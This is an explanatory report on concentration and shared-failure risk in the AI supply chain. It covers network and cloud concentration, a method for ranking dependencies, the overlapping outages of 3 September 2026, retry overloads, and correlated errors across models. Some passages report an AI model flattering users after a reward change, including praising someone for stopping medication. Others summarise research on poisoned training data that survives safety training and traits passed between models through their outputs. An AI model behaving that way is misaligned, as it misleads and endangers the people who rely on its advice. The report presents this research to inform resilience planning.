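| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 83 |

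Hardware is the most concentrated part by every measure in the table. But some of the measured concentration comes from the method, because every search names one of the 36 seed providers, and those providers would collect a large share of the links in almost any industry. Cen and colleagues note that the figure of 28 for models is below 36, and treat this as evidence of both concentration and good coverage. The figure could equally be low because the press writes more about some seed providers than others.

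The evidence on whether concentration is rising is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have both trended upwards, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which suggests falling concentration. These results are compatible because the network has gained many small companies, which increases inequality, while the links at the top are now spread over more large ones.

Market shares provide a check that doesn't depend on news coverage. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports data from the analysts Synergy Research Group showing that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. The three had 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), so their combined share fell slightly while the market grew by 55%. SpaceX, which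 now owns the AI company xAI, has 3%, and Anthropic has 2%.

These shares give an HHI of about 0.14, the same as a market split equally among roughly seven companies. This is much more concentrated than the hardware links on the map, as Cen and colleagues expected for measures based on revenue. The comparison is approximate because cloud spending includes non-AI computing and excludes chip sales.

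The best figures on dependence on AI in particular come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents its fourth survey of the sector, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, a figure that also appears in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they knew these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

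About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 73% for the top three cloud providers, though the categories may not match exactly. In that survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of those reported, and the top three data providers for 33%. Firms varied more in the models they used than in the clouds that ran them, so firms that changed models might still have relied on the same cloud.

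### What a map of public deals leaves out

A link on Cen and colleagues' map means that a public document mentions a relationship between two organisations. It doesn't show how much traffic passes between them or what would stop without that relationship. A company trying out a model for writing advertisements and a hospital group using the same model to sort emergency referrals each get one link, even though the hospital group's link matters far more in an outage.

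Private contracts are missing. The airline in the earlier example might never announce which model its chatbot uses, and most small customers have no reason to issue a press release. Coverage is densest around the seed providers and favours English-language pages that Google shows to someone in San Francisco. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses to make advanced chips, isn't among the six highest organisations by SpringRank, although it is upstream of the one in first place. This is probably because the searches started from model providers, which are several steps away from ASML.

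News coverage also affects the concentration figures, because a relationship counts again in each month that a document mentions it. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, whereas a contract that was reported once counts only once, even if it is still running. About 80% of the monthly entries are each based on a single document.

The map can also show old deals, because it records each relationship's status on the day of publication. An entry from an article about 2022 lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while an article from April 2026 describes the partnership as no longer exclusive. Anyone looking for current dependencies would have to restrict the date range and check the sources.

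The map also combines Google's parent company, its AI laboratory DeepMind and its Gemini models into one organisation. This makes sense for studying market power, but a study of outages needs to separate them, because a fault in Gemini's answers and a power failure in a Google data centre would affect different customers.

The map can still show indirect suppliers, as with ByteDance, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also gives a short list of organisations whose traffic and spare capacity would be worth knowing.

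### Maps of models and data

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, and records 356 cases where one of these was needed to build another. By March 2023 the hubs included The Pile, a collection of text that Meta, Microsoft and others had used to train models, and the ChatGPT API, which many new products relied on.

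Failures at those two hubs would spread differently. If the ChatGPT API stopped, products that called it would stop too unless they had a substitute, whereas models already trained on The Pile would keep working if it disappeared. But a flaw in The Pile could already be present in every model trained on it. The same type of link represents both dependencies, so a reader has to work out which kind of failure could spread along it.

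Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for items that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month without describing its training data, and the entries for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude listed no dependencies. The catalogue is now mainly of historical interest, but this gap affects any map that relies on what companies disclose.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that others can download and change. A developer might fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. Models adapted from one another form family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, though only two of its 18 direct offspring had any of their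 own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

Models derived from other models tend to have thinner documentation. On average, a parent model's description was about twice as long as its offspring's, and around 30% of derived models had descriptions containing phrases that suggest automatic generation. A company that downloads a model from far down a family tree may therefore learn little about where it came from. Correcting a flaw in the original model also doesn't change the copies that others have already downloaded.

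Laufer and colleagues counted only the family links that developers had recorded, and their data exclude closed models such as Claude. They compared models' descriptions and labels, such as licences and languages, but did not test how the models behaved. The family trees therefore show where a model could have inherited a flaw, but not whether related models make correlated errors. Developers also sometimes combine two models into one, which can join separate trees. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if this became common, nearly all the models on the site could end up in a single connected network.

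### Ranking dependencies inside one organisation

A hospital or bank can find out which of its services call a model and what staff would do without it, details that no public map contains. Changing models is often hard. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that AI supply chains lack the redundancy of conventional ones, and that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another.

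*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a method for ranking these dependencies. An organisation lists every AI component behind each important service, including those hidden in purchased software. It then assesses each component's criticality, meaning how badly the service would suffer without it, and how the service could continue. A component is substitutable if another model could replace it in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as fixed rules or manual work. If neither is possible, it is irreducible. The organisation uses both assessments to place each component in one of four tiers.

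| Tier | Criticality | Without the component | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler process can take over | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Watch for growing reliance on it |
| 4 | Low | Another model can take over | Monitor it as usual |

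Suppose a bank sends details of every card payment to an outside company's model, which estimates the risk of fraud. The model's criticality is high, because without this estimate the bank must either hold the payment or let it through unchecked. If the bank has scrapped its old rule-based system and has no second model, the dependency is in Tier 1. Shelby reaches the same result for a similar transaction-monitoring model. If the bank has kept the old rules up to date, the dependency appears to be in Tier 2.

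Some invented figures show why the bank should test that. The bank handles 40,000 payments an hour, and the model sends 1% of them, or 400, to human analysts. The bank has 30 analysts who each check up to 20 payments an hour, or 600 in total. If the model fails and the bank returns to its old rules, which are cruder and flag 5% of payments, the analysts receive 2,000 an hour and the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour. If the bank has set a limit of 3,000 waiting payments, it reaches that limit in just over two hours.

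The bank would need 63 analysts to survive a four-hour outage, but 20 would be enough on a normal day, and a manager might see the other ten as waste. Shelby argues that a fallback without the necessary staff and practice is fictional, even if it is on record. By that standard, the bank's dependency is still in Tier 1 for any outage longer than about two hours.

The bank must also decide when a model has failed even though it still returns answers. Shelby recommends testing it with cases whose correct answers are known. The bank could send the model 500 known frauds every hour. If the model normally catches 460, the bank might switch to the old rules whenever the number falls below 425. This would reveal a sudden decline but could miss the model's failure to catch a type of fraud that isn't in the test cases. The model's owner may also change it without notice, and the bank can't inspect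 the model to see what happened.

Ranking components one at a time can miss a supplier that several of them share. If the same model company also runs the bank's customer chatbot, an outage sends customers to the telephone lines while thousands of payments are waiting for review. Employees who were the backup for both services can't do both jobs at once. Shelby therefore adds a separate assessment of each supplier across all the services that use it.

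The method relies on judgement, and Shelby acknowledges that it has no numerical scale for substitutability. It also covers only one organisation at a time. The bank might sign a contract with a second model company and move its fraud check securely into Tier 2, without knowing that a dozen other banks have chosen the same backup. Only someone able to compare many organisations' records could discover this, which is one reason Britain has special rules for critical suppliers.

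## What happens when a widely used AI service goes down?

A company that relies on Claude might name OpenAI's ChatGPT or SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Grok as its backup. On the morning of 3 September 2026, all three services had outages at once.

### The morning of 3 September

Times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was then four hours ahead of New York. Most come from WIRED and from *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's public notices published by the monitoring company Pulsetic.

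| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Anthropic begins to report errors in several Claude models |
| 13:30 | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is failing on all its platforms |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 15:25 | Anthropic says only two Claude models still have problems |
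| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident resolved |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI declares Grok healthy |

Claude's failure was partial, with high error rates in some models. Anthropic found the cause within about 20 minutes, but the errors continued for another two and a half hours.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, counting ChatGPT as affected from 14:43 until Claude recovered at 16:16. OpenAI fixed its routing error after 34 minutes, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors. The overlap was therefore probably less severe than 93 minutes suggests.

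Google's Gemini may have been a fourth case. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that outside monitors recorded the Gemini API failing more often between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google's public record shows no incident that day.

Customers had to work out which services were failing while the outages were under way. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), a series of notices from Duke University in North Carolina, announced the OpenAI problem at 15:11 and added Claude at 15:29, two hours after Claude's errors began. A student who read the first notice and switched to Claude could have found it failing too.

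### Was there a common cause?

SpaceXAI confirmed that an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, took Grok down. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners", companies that rent its machines, but did not name them or explain the fault. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) adds only that Elon Musk promised corrective action. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without saying whose.

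Anthropic could well be one of the affected partners. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced in May that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. The two companies' first notices on 3 September were seven minutes apart. Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Colossus 1 would have removed only part of its capacity, which is consistent with a partial failure.

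A fault inside Colossus 1 alone might have left Grok working. Anthropic rented all the computing capacity there, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, so Grok was probably running on other machines. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres. However, Anthropic also gets capacity at a second site, Colossus II, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). A fault there, or in something both sites share, could have affected both companies.

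CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the first confirmed failure, although the times it lists put Claude seven minutes earlier. The order of the status notices doesn't settle which service failed first, because a notice shows when a company reported a problem, and the fault may have begun earlier.

The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is weaker. OpenAI didn't mention an outside supplier, and its trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, reported no outage that day, and neither did Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Tauschek suggests that users leaving Claude and Grok might have put extra load on ChatGPT, but gives no evidence that they did. A routing error doesn't sound like an overload, though extra traffic could have made its effects worse. OpenAI's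 traffic figures for those 80 minutes would help show whether it did.

The overlap could also be a coincidence. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described outages as common but three at once as unusual. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports the companies' own figures over 90 days, when ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. If these two failed independently and at random times, they would be down together for an average of about three minutes every 90 days, which is equivalent to one 93-minute overlap in roughly eight years.

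Outages may cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers make changes. If all of them fell within a 50-hour working week, ChatGPT and Claude outages would overlap like this about once every two and a half years. All three services failing together by chance, including Grok, would be much rarer. But if Grok and Claude failed from the same cause, the only coincidence is that ChatGPT failed on the same morning. A shared cause seems the most likely reading of the public evidence, but it depends on a link between Memphis and Claude that neither company has confirmed.

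### Why an overload can outlast its trigger

Software often repeats a request that fails. This works well for brief faults, but if a service is failing because it has too many requests, each repeat adds to the overload.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. The programs that use it try each request up to four times. A fault disables half the servers for ten minutes, and the programs resend the requests that fail. When engineers restore the servers, the service is still overloaded. Assume that while overloaded it completes only 600 useful requests a second, because it uses the rest of its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

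Let f be the share of attempts that fail, with the same chance each time. The share of requests that fail all four times is f⁴, so the service eventually answers 800(1 − f⁴) requests a second. It can complete only 600, which gives

800(1 − f⁴) = 600, so f⁴ = 0.25 and f ≈ 0.71

Each request then leads to an average of 1 + f + f² + f³, or about 2.56, attempts. The service receives about 2,050 attempts a second, which is twice what it can handle. This happens even though all its servers work and it has no more users than before the fault.

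Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues described the pattern in 2021, and Huang and colleagues found more cases in companies' public incident reports in 2022. In the example, the service could easily handle 800 requests a second before the fault, but afterward it can't recover until new requests fall below 600. Its operators would have to turn away more than a quarter of its users or get the programs to stop retrying.

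Caches can have a similar effect. A cache keeps recent answers so that the system behind it doesn't have to produce them again. If a cache normally handles 90% of requests, the system behind it receives only 10%. After a restart the cache is empty, and that system receives every request, ten times its usual traffic.

Queues also prolong an outage. If the same service stops completely for an hour and every request waits, about 2.9 million requests will be waiting when it returns. If it can handle only 200 requests a second more than its normal load, it will need four hours to clear them. Many chatbot users will have given up by then, but a company that has sent thousands of documents for overnight processing still wants the results. Tauschek points out that AI agents add to the difficulty, because one failed request can interrupt several minutes of work and leave changes half finished.

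Some overloads end when their trigger is removed. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 a change to its traffic routing accidentally sent ChatGPT's web users to a small part of the available capacity, which became overloaded. OpenAI reversed the change, and service recovered about 40 minutes after the trouble began. It is unknown whether retries lengthened any of the outages on 3 September. Retries could explain why Claude took so long to recover after Anthropic found the cause, but so could a slow repair.

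### How much spare capacity would rivals need?

A failed service's users can also overload its rivals. Suppose n providers are the same size and each has a normal load of 1 and a capacity of 1 + a, where a is spare capacity, as in Motter and Lai's model. If one fails and its users divide evenly among the others, each survivor receives an extra 1/(n − 1). The survivors cope only if

a ≥ 1/(n − 1)

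Three providers therefore each need 50% spare capacity to withstand the failure of one. With 40%, the remaining two would each receive 1.5 times their normal load but could handle only 1.4 times, so both would fail. The spread factor R for this first step jumps from 0 to 2 as spare capacity drops below 50%.

In practice, many users would wait or do something else. If only a share s of them switch to another service, each of the n − 1 remaining services needs spare capacity of s/(n − 1).

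| Providers | If everyone switches | If 30% switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | 20% | 6% |

These figures assume that all requests need equal work, that the providers are equal in size and at their normal load when the failure happens, and that none of them limits new traffic. If the failed provider is instead four times as large as each of two rivals and 30% of its users switch, each rival needs 60% spare capacity rather than 15%. With three equal providers, the requirement doubles from 15% to 30% if the 30% of users who switch send every request to both survivors as a precaution.

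Simultaneous failures are even harder to absorb. If k of n equal providers fail and all their customers switch, the remaining providers need spare capacity equal to k/(n − k) of their normal load. With four providers and three down, the fourth would need 300%. No company is likely to leave that many expensive chips idle. It would more probably limit each customer's requests, which would keep the service running but leave most of the new customers without a substitute.

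Little is known about how many people switch to another service during an outage. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). But some of those people may only have been curious and never used either chatbot. Businesses may switch more slowly than individuals because, as Ticong notes, an application tied to one company's API switches automatically only if its developers have prepared for it.

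Users can also overload a rival service when the one they are leaving hasn't failed. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that followed a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's work for the US military. New users may have caused the outage, but the main evidence for this is its timing.

Adding backup providers can spread an outage that would otherwise have stayed with one company, if customers switch quickly and completely. Banks whose fraud checks switch automatically to the same backup would move their whole load to it within seconds, whereas chatbot users switch gradually over about an hour, and many never switch at all.

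### When the fault is in the cloud or the network

An AI service can go down even when its models are working. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat, Slack and many other services for much of the day. It began in the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. According to Tauschek, two automatic processes interfered with each other's timing and left the database's address record empty in one region, us-east-1 in Virginia. Programs that looked up the address got no answer, so they couldn't reach the database, which was otherwise intact.

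The failure then spread from one AWS service to another. Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines, and the systems that distribute traffic, run small programs and check identities also had problems. After the database returned, backlogs and unreliable health checks delayed the rest of the recovery, and the incident lasted more than 14 hours. Companies far from Virginia lost service because important control systems and many customers' applications were concentrated there.

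Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 spread differently. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The company's systems sent the file to machines throughout its network, where it crashed the software that handles traffic. The main disruption lasted just over three hours, and full recovery took almost six. This was a common-cause failure in which every machine received the same bad file, so having machines in many countries gave little protection. Websites and chatbots that relied on Cloudflare became unreachable even where their own servers were working.

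In June 2025, a faulty settings update disabled many of Google Cloud's services for about three hours, and a Cloudflare storage service that relied on an outside supplier failed with them. Several other Cloudflare products, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers, then stopped working properly for two and a half hours. A company that used Google Cloud and kept Cloudflare as its backup would have lost both.

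An outage can also take longer to handle when the tools for responding to it depend on the service that failed. When an operator's mistake disabled Amazon's S3 storage service in 2017, the console for updating Amazon's public status page also failed because it relied on S3. In 2021 a maintenance command cut off Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair.

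### What user reports can measure

The network-testing company Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, AWS and Azure from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) explains that Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

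Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT had a combined six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. A day when two services had disruptions counts as two.

Growth in use, rather than worse reliability, probably explains part of the more than eightfold increase in AI service disruptions in a year. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which would pull down its median for the whole period. By March 2026 it averaged 2,830 reports a day. If its median were, hypothetically, 250, an average day that month would count as a disruption. ChatGPT already had a large audience in early 2025, so its threshold was harder to exceed. It still had four of the five days with the most reports for any of the AI services, including about 68,000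 on 2 December 2025.

The number of Downdetector reports depends on how many people use a service, how annoyed they are and whether they think to visit the site. It doesn't measure how long servers were down, as NoCode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 8.5× in a year* points out. Claude may have been available for most of the quarter in which it had 39 disruption days. Uptime figures for the 90 days around the September outages imply about 13 hours of downtime for Claude's website and eight for ChatGPT, though each company decides how to count a partial failure.

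It is also hard to tell from user reports what caused an outage. A person who can't log in to ChatGPT sees the same error whether the fault is at OpenAI, at a cloud company or in the network between them. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes this problem. The AWS outage produced more than 315,000 reports about AWS itself, and an Azure failure nine days later produced nearly 96,000. Some people who reported a broken AI service on those days were probably seeing the effects of these cloud failures.

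The most useful feature of outage reports for finding chokepoints is their timing. If reports about several services rise together, investigators have a reason to look for a shared supplier. The method works badly for business systems, because customers of an airline whose chatbot has failed will complain to the airline rather than report an AI outage. It is almost useless for detecting wrong answers that nobody notices.

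### Harm beyond lost work

Accounts of the 3 September outages describe failed requests and interrupted work. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in its AI incident record, mentions no physical harm. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classes an outage that July as a limited incident because it didn't affect critical infrastructure. Both entries contain AI-generated text, and neither is an investigation. An undated University of Iowa notice about problems with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reports no direct effect on the university's users.

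News coverage of chatbot outages is weak evidence about their effects on hospitals, emergency services and government offices. If a doctor waits an hour for an AI summary of a patient's history, the delay may appear in the patient's record but not in a news story about chatbots. The hospital might not know that the summary tool used Claude. To measure such harm, researchers would need to compare the times of known outages with waiting times, cancelled appointments and ambulance delays at organisations that use the affected models.

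The outages were also short. Many offices can manage for three hours with phone calls and paper, but perhaps not for three days.

### When somebody withdraws the service

A model can also become unavailable because someone decides to withdraw it. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. In August 2025 it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because of complaints. Engineers had no fault to repair in either case, and the affected users all lost access at the same time.

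The supplier of a model can lose its own supplier in the same way. According to SpaceX's filing, Anthropic's computing deal costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Musk has also said that SpaceX may take the machines back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk.

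Ninety days may be enough to rewrite an application for another model, but replacing hundreds of thousands of chips could take longer if other cloud companies have none to spare. Anthropic would then have to ration Claude, and some of its customers would move to the same few rivals. Those rivals would again need enough spare capacity for the new customers, but they would have weeks to prepare instead of minutes.

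## Can one flaw in a shared model cause errors everywhere at once?

Switching to a rival's model protects a company only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes. Two products can share a mistake because they run on the same base model, or because separately built models have learned the same error. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, calls the first risk concentration and the second correlation. Concentration also covers shared providers and infrastructure, while correlation can arise without a common provider or an outage (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*).

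The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which draws on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, warns that AI failures could spread across entire industries. The study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly warned in January 2025 that if finance and health care both relied on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt both sectors at once. Experiments on the models themselves give a better idea of how often they err together.

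### One update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, changing ChatGPT's behaviour for about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good answers, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the change weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial preferred it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update.

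Users noticed over the weekend and posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response took about five days in all. Nobody knows how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime.

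This was a common-cause failure, and a single repair ended it for everyone. The flaw was unusually easy to spot because flattery appears in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's intermittent faults later that year lasted more than a month, and an error about an obscure tax rule could last much longer. Companies that use a fixed version of a model through an API don't receive an update like this until they choose a newer version, which protects them from new flaws but delays repairs.

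### How a fine-tuned model inherits a flaw

A base model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights with a much smaller set of examples, so it tends to correct a flaw only if the examples relate to that flaw. Suppose a base model confuses two medicines with similar names. A pharmacy chain fine-tunes it to write in the company's style, and an insurer fine-tunes it to sort claims. If neither set of examples mentions the two medicines, both products will probably still confuse them.

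Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this kind of inheritance in 2025 by measuring more than 30 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. They swapped the fine-tuning data between different base models and measured the biases again. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. Random variation in training had some effect, but the base model mattered most.

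In another 2025 paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted four kinds of flaw in the training data of base models. With only 0.1% of the data affected, three of the four were still measurable after the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. The fourth, a tendency to ignore safety rules, did not persist, probably because that later training deals directly with such behaviour. The largest model had about seven billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

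A model can also pick up a trait from the output of another model built on the same base. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, developed the same preference. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Developers often train one model on another's output, and reading the lists would not have revealed this trait.

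Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that a customer wants to keep. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on even harmless examples could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A company therefore needs to check that the safeguards in its own version still work, as well as test it for flaws. These experiments show that flaws can pass from a shared model to versions built on it under controlled conditions, but they don't measure what share of flaws survives in commercial products.

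### Different models, same wrong answers

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when everyone uses the same algorithm to make a certain kind of decision, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks. Each firm may gain by adopting the most accurate algorithm, but if they all do, their decisions as a group can be worse than before. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data made systems more likely to fail the same people.

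Those studies predate the current range of competing language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for correlated errors, mistakes that different models make on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions).

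When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One of Meta's models that can read images and a closely related text-only model gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which fits the idea that related models inherit errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

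Buying models from different companies helped only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Expected agreement was more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A hospital that picks the two best models may therefore get two that make similar errors.

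Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An older measure, called error consistency, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

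If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, k is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to every option. On their version, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and current models make far fewer errors on such tests. It is unclear whether their remaining errors are as similar, but the trend gives no reason to expect them to be more varied.

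### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the agreement between models could arise because some questions are harder than others, just as two students who have never met may both fail the hardest question in an exam. When they reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is, the excess agreement shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

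However, this correction can hide a real flaw. It treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong, so a blind spot they all share looks like a set of hard questions. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They could not determine which explanation was right for Helm.

A hospital's main model and its backup can fail on the same patients either because the models share a blind spot or because the cases are hard. The immediate result is the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training might cover a shared blind spot, while hard cases call for a specialist or better information about the patient.

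*Monoculture or Multiplicity* gives further reason not to treat all models as identical. It compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but people were rarely shut out everywhere with no recourse. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's answers, so two companies that use the same base model with different standing instructions will not always make the same mistake.

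Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, because 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random to rank applicants, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, the same 75% would be rejected everywhere. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, so that figure isn't a count of errors.

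In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think such worries are exaggerated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many, because a firm that loses its first choice hires the next person on the list. They accept that a variety of algorithms can provide better information, though a single system that combines them could do as well if it proved practical.

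Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs works less well for other uses of AI. A fraud check has no fixed number of frauds to find, so nothing prevents a shared model from missing every case of a certain type. But they also argue that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Other flaws are also easier to correct in a shared model once someone has noticed them, as the quick repair of ChatGPT showed.

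### Do people adopt the models' errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, but removing 154 suspect questions left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

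Part of this correlation comes from events that are hard for anyone to predict. If two forecasters both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical every time, even though neither has a flaw. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests that unpredictability isn't the whole explanation, provided the earlier research measured errors in a comparable way.

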